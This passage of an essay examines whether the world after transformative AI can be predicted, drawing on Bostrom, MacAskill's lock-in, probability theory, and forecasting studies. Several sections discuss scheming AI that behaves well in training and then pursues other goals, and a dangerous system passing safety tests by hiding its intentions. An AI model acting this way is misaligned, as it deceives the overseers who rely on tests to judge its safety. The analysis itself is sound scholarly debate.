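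Physicists can also discover new limits by thinking harder about theories they already have. In 1982, two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Computer science has limits too, such as the one on Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit from a compact description of it. Theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently, so even fairly small examples can need an impractical amount of time and memory.

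Intelligence doesn't remove limits like these, so predictions based on them are just as good after the transition as before it. But we can usually use these limits only to rule outcomes out, not to predict what will happen. For example, the speed of light limits how fast airliners could fly in 2050, but it doesn't help us predict how fast they will fly.

Limits would be more informative if civilisations eventually came close to them. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, someone will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Funding decisions might then affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. We can already study some technologies that nobody can yet build, by simulating them or calculating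 from known physical laws. So it might be easier to predict what people or machines will be able to do in ten thousand years than in thirty. Bostrom compares this to a traveller who could be anywhere an hour after setting out but will predictably be at her destination after five hours.

The conjecture could be false, because some possible technologies might be too difficult for anyone ever to develop, and others might never seem worth the trouble. Even if it is true, Bostrom notes, having a capability doesn't determine whether or how anyone will use it. Nielsen similarly conceded that the constraints he had described were arguably not the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure that we could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

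### Fog instead of a wall

Hanson thought we could say something about institutions. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", without a sharp horizon. He argued that any creature capable of abstract thought can understand cleverer minds in a general way, and pointed out that we already have sciences of mind, including computer science and the study of animal behaviour, that cover far more than human minds. If we needed new concepts to understand superhuman minds, he saw little reason to think we couldn't develop them or learn them from someone else. People had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work, and groups of people understand things that none of their members could understand alone.

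Economic predictions often require very little knowledge of how anyone thinks. Suppose a company and its competitors can each run extra copies of a brilliant machine researcher for $10 an hour per copy. Competition should push the price of that research towards $10 an hour, whatever the machines are thinking about. Bostrom agreed that we could predict some behaviour this way if there were many independent, competing agents, though he suspected there might not be.

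His track hypothesis works best if a single agent or a united group is in control, while economic reasoning works best if there are many competitors. A world with three or four rival superintelligences might be harder to predict than either of these cases. They could bargain, form alliances or fight, and each one's choices would depend on what it expected the others to do. Even if we knew what they all wanted, we might not be able to predict which of them would get it.

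Economics also assumes that we can tell one buyer or seller from another. Vinge had asked what would happen when people could copy and merge pieces of a self. Yudkowsky wondered in 1998 whether superintelligences would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would be more than one of them. Hanson accepted that new kinds of minds might "somewhat thicken the fog". His argument gives us reason to think we can know something about the world after the transition, but uncertainty could still grow as we approach it.

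### When the future settles down

MacAskill thinks the transition could take us quite suddenly from a wide-open future to one whose course seems clear. He compares this to a roulette ball, which is very hard to predict while the wheel is spinning but a minute later will be sitting in one of the slots. The comparison is his answer to people who expect the future to stay in flux because the past always has.

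In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of civilisation as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature may still vary. For example, MacAskill notes that a society might become trapped in an endless cycle of booms and busts.

Rulers have often tried to make their arrangements permanent. They have failed partly because they die, their successors want different things, and foreigners or inventions upset their plans. Drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*, MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world might succeed with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI):

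1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI control of the country, or builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

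MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Other sources of change could disappear too. Rulers might live indefinitely, or choose the values of the generation that replaces them. Once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, new inventions would no longer upset the existing order.

Lock-in could also begin with a short period of security. Leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If leaders have a 5% risk of losing power each decade, their chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But suppose the risk is 5% over the first ten years, 2.5% over the next twenty, 1.25% over the forty after that, and keeps halving as the periods double. These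 risks add up to 10%, so the leaders have about a 90% chance of staying in power forever.

Lock-in is probably the most speculative argument for a more predictable future. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used it as part of his case that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists it among the weakest points of that case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The plan for an AGI-enforced constitution assumes that engineers can reliably give an AGI the goal they intend. If they can't, the AGI might lock in something nobody wanted. MacAskill also points out that even a world dictator might later give up power or have a change of heart.

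Rivalry doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in. If it is much easier to defend a star system than to conquer one, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore argues that the way people first allocate resources in space could shape the future for a very long time. The choice between an auction and "finders keepers" might matter for millions of years. But if attackers have the advantage, the struggle could continue and no outcome would be locked in.

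Suppose that lock-in does happen, and that everyone knows the transition will come in the 2040s and its results will be locked in by 2050. Each decade before the 2040s adds 2 bits of uncertainty, but its effects fade before the distant future. The 2040s add 10 bits, and their effects last. Each later decade adds a hundredth of a bit. The table gives a forecaster's uncertainty, in bits, at the start of each year.

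| Question | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the world be like in ten years? | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.01 |
| What will the world be like in 3000? | 10.95 | 10.95 | 10.95 | 0.95 |

Uncertainty about the next ten years peaks at the transition and then almost disappears. By 2050, a forecaster is less uncertain about the year 3000 than a forecaster in 2020 was about 2030. But the forecaster in 2020 may be certain that the future will settle down and still not know what it will settle into.

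MacAskill's own estimate is much more modest. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how good or bad it turns out to be) to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The standard deviation would then be only about 18% lower in 2100 than it is now.

A forecaster who knew what would be locked in might still be unable to describe life under it. MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution might have locked in some of their values, if the United States builds superintelligence first and bases AGI-enforced institutions on those values. Someone in 1790 who knew that the Constitution would still be in force today could have predicted that Americans would still elect a president and a Congress, but couldn't have deduced that they would have railways, antibiotics or computers.

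## Whether maximal uncertainty is coherent

People who predict that a superintelligence will expand into space, or that an AGI-enforced constitution will last a thousand years, assume that we know something about the world after the transition, though their predictions may well be wrong. The strongest form of Unpredictability is that we know nothing about that world. It isn't obvious what this claim means, or whether anyone could really believe it.

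In Robin Hanson's 1998 debate, Michael Nielsen wrote that we can predict an event to some extent when we don't give all the possibilities the same probability. The 1996 American presidential election was partly predictable because, although nobody knew the result beforehand, people had good reason to give Bill Clinton a much better chance than Bob Dole. On this reading, a future is completely unpredictable if every possibility gets equal probability. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to call a world run by superintelligent machines unpredictable in this sense.

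Defining maximal uncertainty as equal probabilities is at least precise, since they give the highest entropy possible for any finite list of possibilities. Under the familiar principle of indifference, we assign equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart. But it is difficult to decide how to count the possibilities.

### Equal chances for everything

Suppose a forecaster has no idea what superintelligence will do to people. She lists two outcomes, that people die out and that they survive, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Without learning anything about AI, she then splits survival into two outcomes, depending on whether people stay in control of the world. She now has three outcomes at 1/3 each, so her probability of extinction has fallen from 50% to 33%. If she had instead split extinction into deliberate killing and death as a side effect of something else,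 it would have risen to 67%.

Even with the right list of outcomes, nobody with ordinary probabilities can be maximally uncertain about every question at once. If she gives three outcomes a probability of 1/3 each, she has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which will happen, the maximum for three. But her uncertainty about whether people will die out is only 0.92 bits, and the maximum for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit. To be maximally uncertain about each outcome separately, she would have to give all three a 50% chance. Her probabilities would then add up to 150%, even though only one of the outcomes can happen.

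Longer lists make this worse. If she thinks 1,024 worlds equally likely and people are alive in 24 of them, she has 10 bits of uncertainty about which world will come and is 97.7% sure that it won't contain people. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky called the prediction that Kasparov will win "more specific than maximum entropy", since a vast number of final positions would refute it. But giving every final position an equal chance favours whichever result covers the most positions. One commenter there said that if you are 99.9999% sure of an outcome that covers 99.9999% of all possible states, you know nothing. That is fair about how much skill the prediction takes, but it is still a very confident forecast to someone whose life depends on the other 0.0001%.

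The principle of indifference seems right for coins and dice, but Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that people make them to behave that way. A falling die turns about three axes. If we applied the principle to its angles, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners much of the time.

With quantities that vary smoothly, she can get different answers without splitting anything. Suppose she knows only that after the transition the world economy will take between one and ten years to double. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than two years is 1/9, or 11%. She could instead describe the same economies by how many times they double in a decade, which is also between one and ten. Doubling in less than two years means doubling more than five times in a decade. If every number of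 doublings in that range is equally likely, the chance of that is 5/9, or 56%.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that "random" means nothing when applied to a superintelligence until somebody specifies how the superintelligence is selected. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is drawn. It is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random on the circle's edge, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle.

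Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. If a machine picks a length and then cuts a cube with sides of that length, on his view we should spread our probabilities evenly over lengths and calculate the probabilities of volumes from them. This can't help with the economy, because the doubling time and the number of doublings describe the same fact, so neither explains the other. It would help with superintelligence only if we already knew which variables explain the others, but we supposedly know nothing about that future.

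Equal probabilities may not exist if the list of possibilities never ends. Suppose the transition could come in any future year, with no last year. If each year gets the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities of enough years add up to more than 1. If each year gets zero, the usual rule for adding up an endless series gives a total of zero, when it should be 1. Some mathematicians drop that rule to allow equal probabilities of zero, but then any finite stretch of years also has zero probability. A forecaster who claimed to know nothing about the date would have to give zero probability to the transition happening in the next billion years. She could use physical limits to rule out some futures and perhaps make the list finite, but then she would know something, and she would still have to choose how to divide the probability among the remaining possibilities.

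A more general method is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what the forecaster knows. This too requires a list of outcomes, along with some facts, or constraints. Suppose she thinks the average wait for the transition is 20 years and knows nothing else. The maximum-entropy distribution is then exponential and gives a 39% chance of a transition within ten years. If she also knows that the wait can't exceed 40 years, the distribution spreads the probability evenly over those 40 years, and the chance drops to 25%. The method is a good way to avoid assuming more than she knows, but it can't produce a forecast if she knows nothing.

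*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, another LessWrong post, favours putting numbers on uncertainty but argues that a 15% chance of doom differs in structure from the chance that a bridge will collapse. The hopeful reply is that starting probabilities matter less as evidence comes in, so someone who learned enough about algorithms, economics and politics would reach nearly the same forecast whatever probabilities she started with. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone defending maximal uncertainty, because it works only if we can find out a great deal.

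### The life of a random person

John Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which place in it they would occupy. Some people argue that AI is putting us behind a real veil of ignorance. If you set off walking in a random direction, you can expect tomorrow's surroundings to look like today's, but if you set off in a plane, a better guess is the average of what there is everywhere on Earth. Similarly, the more AI changes the world, the less you can infer about your future position from your present one. At the extreme, you are completely uncertain about your place in society, and your best guess is that your life will resemble that of a randomly selected human.

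The last step derives a rather detailed forecast from complete uncertainty. About 71% of the Earth's surface is water, so the passenger who knows nothing should be fairly confident that there will be sea below her. Similarly, someone who earns $80,000 a year after tax is in the richest 0.3% of the world. If she is equally likely to end up anywhere in the world's income distribution, she has a 99.7% chance of leaving that group and an even chance of living on less than the world median, about $3,500 a year.

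These numbers depend on the reference class, the group from which she imagines being drawn. Among Americans, the median income is about $30,000 after tax. Among everyone who has ever lived, the typical person was poorer than today's median, in societies where life expectancy was often around thirty. Among all animals, the typical life is a struggle against starvation and rivals. Proponents of the argument recommend widening the class as we expect more change, and they warn that the typical life gets worse as it widens. But her ignorance doesn't determine how wide the class should be. She could equally well choose a class of mostly future machine minds, whose lives might be wonderful or terrible.

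She also can't infer what the positions will be worth from having an equal chance of each. If AI makes the world a hundred times richer and the distribution keeps its shape, the person in the middle will have $350,000 a year.

People use the veil to argue that well-off people should support a fairer society out of self-interest, as a kind of insurance. That argument may still hold despite these objections. A rich person needs only to see a real chance of losing her position, say 20%, even if she doesn't think every position is equally likely.

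### A range instead of a number

A reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* asked its author whether we should start with 50/50 odds that a superintelligence will spend its time building anime cat-girls. The author thought not, and suggested that the right attitude might be Knightian uncertainty, an economics term for uncertainty that nobody can put a number on.

Imprecise probability represents a state of belief mathematically by a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. A forecaster who thinks the chance of extinction is somewhere between 10% and 40%, and won't be more specific, has an imprecise probability. Total ignorance is represented by the whole range from 0 to 1.

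Representing ignorance with a set of probability assignments avoids the problem that probabilities depend on how the outcomes are listed. If someone knows nothing about which of three outcomes will happen, her set includes every way of dividing a total probability of 1 among them, so the probability of each ranges from 0 to 1. Splitting one outcome into two leaves the ranges for the others unchanged. She can also hold this attitude to every question at once, as long as logic doesn't settle the answers. If "we know nothing about the world after the transition" has a coherent meaning, this is probably it.

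The same reader doubted that anyone could live with such a belief. You might be offered a bet about a separate world whose fate can't affect you. You would win a billion dollars if superintelligence spared the people there and lose one cent if it killed them. Refusing would be absurd, and accepting seems to imply that you have a probability, though it implies only that you put the chance of survival above one in 100 billion. The author answered that they would tend to refuse bets near even odds and accept them more readily at odds further from even, which suggests a range like 30% to 70% rather than total ignorance. Under one cautious rule, you judge every bet by the least favourable probability in your range, so someone whose range went down to zero would refuse the billion-dollar bet.

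A forecaster who starts with the full range also can't learn. Suppose some evidence about a new AI system is 100 times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. The table shows how this evidence changes various starting probabilities that the system is safe.

| Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

A forecaster whose range moves from between 10% and 90% to between 92% and 99.9% has learned a lot. But if she starts with the full range from 0 to 1, it includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Whatever the evidence, short of proof, some of these stay close to zero, and her range does not change. If she began in total ignorance about superintelligence, no amount of research could make her less ignorant, and her range would be the same after a thousand reassuring tests as after a thousand alarming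 ones.

Narrower ranges can behave even more strangely. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied what they called dilation, in which evidence widens a range whatever the evidence turns out to be. Someone is going to learn which one of several possibilities is true, and each answer would leave her with a range for some event that strictly contains the range she had before.

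Two coins are enough to produce maximal uncertainty. Each coin is fair, but a hidden mechanism may connect them. Nobody knows what it does, and it might make the coins always match, make them always differ, or do nothing. Someone is about to toss the first coin and then the second.

| What the mechanism does | Chance of heads on the second coin, before any toss | After the first lands heads | After the first lands tails |
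|---|---|---|---|
| Makes them always match | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Makes them match three times in four | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Makes them always differ | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Before the first toss, every row gives the second coin a 50% chance of landing heads. After the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. The forecaster therefore knows in advance that watching the first toss will take her from an exact probability to total ignorance about the second.

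Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe this as "a uniform loss of precision by conditioning". They note that it conflicts with the familiar result for single probabilities that free information is worth having before a final decision. Suppose she is offered a bet on the second coin that pays $110 for heads and costs $100 for tails. Before the first toss she wants the bet, because it is worth $5 to her on average. Once she has seen the first coin, she will refuse it if she follows the cautious rule, because on the least favourable probability she is certain to lose $100. She might therefore pay a dollar beforehand not to see the first coin.

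Dilation doesn't contradict the theorem that evidence reduces uncertainty on average, because the law of total variance holds for each row of the table separately. In the top and bottom rows, the first toss removes all uncertainty about the second. In the third row it removes none. No row has more uncertainty after the toss, but the rows' probabilities for the second toss move apart. The rows resemble a panel of experts who give the same forecast today but will interpret tomorrow's news in opposite ways. Dilation is like a rise in disagreement, in the first section's sense, but within one person's beliefs.

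Something like this could well happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a new system is safe, and engineers are about to test it. One theory is that safe systems pass the test and dangerous ones fail. Another is that a dangerous system passes by hiding its intentions, while a safe one makes honest mistakes and fails. If she has no idea how much weight to give each theory, either result will widen the range of probabilities she gives to the system being safe. This may be the best way to make sense of someone's claim that she knows less as she reads more about AI.

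Dilation requires that she can't rule out a connection between the two coins. If she knew they were independent, her probability for the second would stay at 50%. Some philosophers who favour imprecise probability think that the most startling published examples of dilation depend on mishandling independence. Dilation also gives no general reason to expect growing uncertainty, since other evidence, such as a look at the hidden mechanism, would narrow the range. Someone who claims total ignorance from the start can't appeal to dilation or say that the future is becoming harder to predict, because her range already runs from 0 to 1 and can't get any wider.

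### What not knowing allows you to conclude

People draw practical conclusions from ignorance about AI, and they draw opposite ones.

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that most living Americans have spent their lives in a period of American dominance without truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to end it. Nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, and he thought nobody could foresee the effects of AI beyond the short term. He wrote that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" to predictions of a high risk of extinction, and that every specific scenario is unlikely. He also thought that long discussion makes people gloomy for a bad reason, which is that it is much easier to describe how everything might end than how it might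 hold together. He concluded that we should "take the plunge" with AI because the old stability is ending anyway.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to this argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what to expect, and that would not comfort anyone. He then tried to work out what better argument Cowen might have in mind.

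One candidate is a base rate. No invention has ever killed everyone, so without strong evidence we should assume that the next one won't. Alexander replied that one human-like species has given rise to a cleverer one about a dozen times, and each time the newcomers wiped out their predecessors. LessWrong users call this exchange "reference class tennis". Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, reviewed the analogies people use and found that they support starting probabilities of human extinction from AGI by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Most of the classes don't support better-than-even odds of extinction, but the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom.

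Another candidate is to treat extinction as one possibility among a hundred, which gives it a chance of about 1%. Alexander answered that we can always invent more scenarios, each of which lowers the apparent chance of extinction. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium or give us cookies for religious reasons. This approach again uses the principle of indifference, with a list chosen to suit the conclusion. Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely if we describe it in enough detail, but extinction covers many scenarios. If people die out in thirty of a hundred equally likely futures, each future has a 1% chance, but extinction has a 30% chance.

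Alexander's own rule is that if you are totally uncertain about a statement such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% probability. Applied generally, the rule would give three mutually exclusive outcomes 50% each, for a total of 150%. He could answer that someone who knows the outcomes exclude one another isn't totally uncertain about them. He uses the rule to show that a very low number can't be a neutral expression of ignorance. Anyone who gives a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction is claiming to know something and should explain what it is. His own estimate of 33% doesn't come from the rule.

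A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* argued that if we really were radically uncertain about how safe AI is, optimists should become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Someone who had been 95% sure of doom should then probably move towards Cowen's position, while someone who had been 99.9% sure of safety should move away from it.

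Cowen's argument about stability is better than his argument about scenarios. He considered whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain that it could land, and replied that we are leaving the ground whatever we do. If every course is equally uncertain, uncertainty is no reason either to avoid AI or to pursue it, so he needs some other reason to go ahead. His reasons are ordinary predictions: cheap intelligence will bring immense benefits and help with other dangers, American leadership will last a little longer, and countries won't manage to cooperate on a slowdown. He expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. A consistent agnostic would have to doubt these predictions as much as the predictions of doom, except perhaps those about the next few years, which Cowen allows we can forecast imperfectly.

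Someone can be sceptical about one number without giving up on forecasting. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* distinguishes "proximate" estimates from "ultimate" ones. During the COVID pandemic, the hospitalisation rate was a proximate estimate and the share of infected people who died was the ultimate one. For AI, researchers can measure how often existing safety techniques fail, or under what conditions a model deceives its users. Getting from such findings to a 15% chance of extinction requires a series of judgments about events that have never happened, and the single number does not show those judgments. Someone could accept this, decline to state a probability of extinction, and still think the danger serious enough to act on.

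### Counting the bad outcomes

Pessimists also try to draw conclusions from ignorance. They argue that a superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and that only a tiny fraction of these are compatible with human survival. They conclude that unless we have a good reason to think training will produce one of those compatible goals, it probably won't. This counting argument uses the same principle as the argument from a hundred scenarios, but reaches the opposite conclusion because pessimists count goals instead of scenarios.

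People draw conclusions of varying strength from the idea that agents with most possible final goals would seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues only that we shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying an AI, that it won't. At the other end, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes their thesis as the claim that AIs trained by methods like today's will have alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill every human as a side effect. That thesis is clearly not maximal uncertainty, and the critique objects that the thesis comes with no test that could show it to be false.

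Belrose and Pope tried to show that counting arguments would also support false conclusions. They were criticizing a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The counting argument is that a well-behaved AI needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have nearly any goal, so there seem to be more possible schemers that training could produce.

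They made an argument of the same form about arithmetic. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer all the problems while matching the 992 training examples has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways get nearly all the other problems wrong. Networks trained like this do learn to add, although the counting argument implies that they should memorise their examples and fail at everything else.

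Networks can represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to get nearly all of their training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training finds good networks instead, even though the bad ones often lie close by. So training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data, and we can infer little from the number of bad solutions about how likely we are to get one.

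Several people replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A simple rule like addition corresponds to many more settings of a network's internal numbers than a complicated rule does. If you count settings instead of rules, the count favours networks that learn to add, and the argument no longer predicts the failure. One commenter then used this reply to revive the worry about goals. A program that contains the words "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in memory, is simpler than one that names helpfulness as the goal. A very capable schemer would give the right answers during training whatever its goal, so training couldn't select for one goal over another. On this view, the success of small networks at addition is weak evidence because they aren't capable of scheming.

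Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities still contributed to the argument. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. Counting works for lottery tickets because each has the same chance. Once we weight the possibilities by how simple they are, or by how much training favours them, the answer depends on the weights. The commenter's example was a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The program learned to go right and ignored the coin. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin, although countless stranger rules would have fitted those games equally well.

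So the dispute depends on evidence about how closely the training of a superintelligence would resemble the training people have already observed. Engineers also spent decades finding methods that stop networks from memorising, so the success of those methods doesn't show that it was wrong to worry beforehand. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a position in between. Most DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, but evolution makes legs easily. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces machines that don't kill us. Until we know, a count of possible minds should move our estimates a little, and by less the more the count departs from how people build AI.

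Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the counting argument can't justify that estimate, because refuting an argument only returns us to what we believed before we heard it. A probability that low needs evidence of its own, and they do offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue.

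### A reason to steer

In 1998, Nick Bostrom objected on practical grounds to the claim that the world after the singularity is totally unpredictable. He pointed out that this is a very strong claim, because it means both that we don't know much about that world and that we can't find out. If we believed it, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since we couldn't anticipate how our actions would affect what came after.

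His argument doesn't apply to ordinary uncertainty, even when it is large. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely futures, half of them good, and a policy would raise the chance of a good one from 50% to 51%. The policy barely reduces a forecaster's uncertainty about which future will come, from 10 bits to 9.9997, but she still has an excellent reason to adopt it. That reason disappears only if the chance of a good future is the same whatever she does, or if she has no idea in which direction her actions would push it. If she can say only that the chance lies somewhere between 0 and 1 under every policy, then every policy has the same best case and the same worst case.

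Even then, she might have a reason to prevent the transition or speed it up. She knows roughly what the present world is like, and she may prefer it to something she knows nothing about, or dislike it enough to take the chance. Bostrom's point about steering is compatible with either choice.

Hardly anyone seems to have held the extreme view consistently. Vinge wrote of an opaque wall and then speculated about what was behind it. Yudkowsky refused in 1998 to say what life would be like after the singularity, but in the same piece he was sure that human civilisation wouldn't survive and that the singularity was a good thing. Cowen, despite his agnosticism, has paid for research on making AI safe. Eugene Leitl probably came closest, but even he preferred a biologist's forecast to a banking expert's.

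## Have forecasts about AI become less accurate?

If the future gets harder to predict as transformative AI approaches, one-year forecasts about AI should have larger errors now than they did a few years ago. Enough forecasts of AI progress have come due to begin checking this, though nobody can yet score a forecast of the world after superintelligence.

A large forecasting error is weak evidence on its own that approaching transformative AI makes the future harder to predict, because almost all forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. A ten-year forecast of the price of aluminium would probably have been wrong too, with no such transition to explain the error. So it helps to know how quickly errors ordinarily grow with the length of the forecast.

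### How errors grow with distance

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how accurately the costs of technologies can be forecast. They gathered yearly figures for 66 products and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For each past year, they used the few years before it to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, reaching up to twenty years ahead.

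Their method takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the last m years and assumes that it will continue. In the model behind the method, each year also brings a random shock with variance K², which shifts the cost for good. Over τ years, these shocks contribute K²τ to the variance of the error. The forecaster has also estimated the trend from only m noisy changes, so her figure for it is off by an amount with variance K²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

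K²(τ + τ²/m)

She also has to estimate K from the same data. If she measures her errors in units of that estimate, the average squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3), or 1.12 when m is 20. The table gives the error variance for m = 20 in units of K².

| Years ahead | From shocks | From the trend estimate | Total | Total × 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 45 |
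| 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 134 |

Extending a forecast from ten years to forty multiplies the variance by eight and the typical error by 2.8. The forty-year row is an extrapolation, since the tests stopped at twenty years. In the tests, errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. The formula fitted well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next. They kept the sudden changes of trend that appear in some of the cost records, so the ordinary rate already includes some breaks.

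They also found that technologies that improve faster are more erratic, which they had no prior reason to expect. On their fitted line, K is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a technology improving at 0.1 a year (in logarithms), the expected improvement over ten years is 1 and the typical error is 0.39. For one improving at 0.5 a year, the expected improvement is 5 and the typical error is 1.64. The faster technology's error is about four times as large, but it is a slightly smaller share of the expected improvement, 33% against 39%.

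If AI progress speeds up and behaves like the technologies on that line, forecasts a fixed number of years ahead will become less accurate, even though nothing new has become unpredictable. But the line compares different technologies, and it's only a guess that a single technology moves along the line as its progress speeds up.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored political predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and the second group also judged whether borders would change. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Under a quadratic scoring rule, where always saying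 50% earns a penalty of 0.25, the average penalty rose by about 0.002 for each extra year ahead on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders.

Some of that rise occurs because rare events are more likely to happen within 25 years than within five, not because foresight gets worse. Of the events in the 42 nuclear questions, one had happened after five years and five had happened after 25. Someone who knew only these frequencies and gave every country the same probability would have seen her penalty rise from 0.023 to 0.105. That is about 0.004 a year, twice as fast as the forecasters' penalty rose.

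A better measure is how well forecasters separate the countries that change from those that don't. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports a score for this. The score is roughly the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a country that changed than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On nuclear proliferation, specialists scored 0.98 for five-year forecasts and 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, while other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

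These groups were small and answered quickly on a crude scale with ten-point steps, and 65% of all the answers were zero. The results also depend on how history turned out. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, the specialists' advantage disappeared. A singularity would be at least as large a shock, so good results on slow-moving questions are weak evidence that forecasts spanning a singularity would be accurate.

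David Bernard of the research organisation Rethink Priorities studied statistical rather than human predictions. He used early results from eight trials of aid programmes, such as cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya, to predict results one to twenty years later. To do this, he estimated from separate data how early outcomes relate to later ones. People tend to attempt long-range forecasts only on easy questions, which can hide the effect of a longer horizon on accuracy, so Bernard compared predictions of the same outcome made at different times before it. For example, he might predict the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of results and then from six.

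The squared error of the forecasts rose by 0.0009 for each extra year, with programme effects measured in standard deviations. The 95% range ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are consistent with no rise. Researchers may have kept following the programmes whose effects were easiest to predict, which would make the measured rise too small.

Old technology forecasts should add to this record, but Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes how hard many of them are to score. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, and it was about 4% too high.

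### The industrial revolution as a test case

None of these studies covers a transition like the one transformative AI would bring. The closest past example is the industrial revolution, which is the benchmark in the definition of transformative AI.

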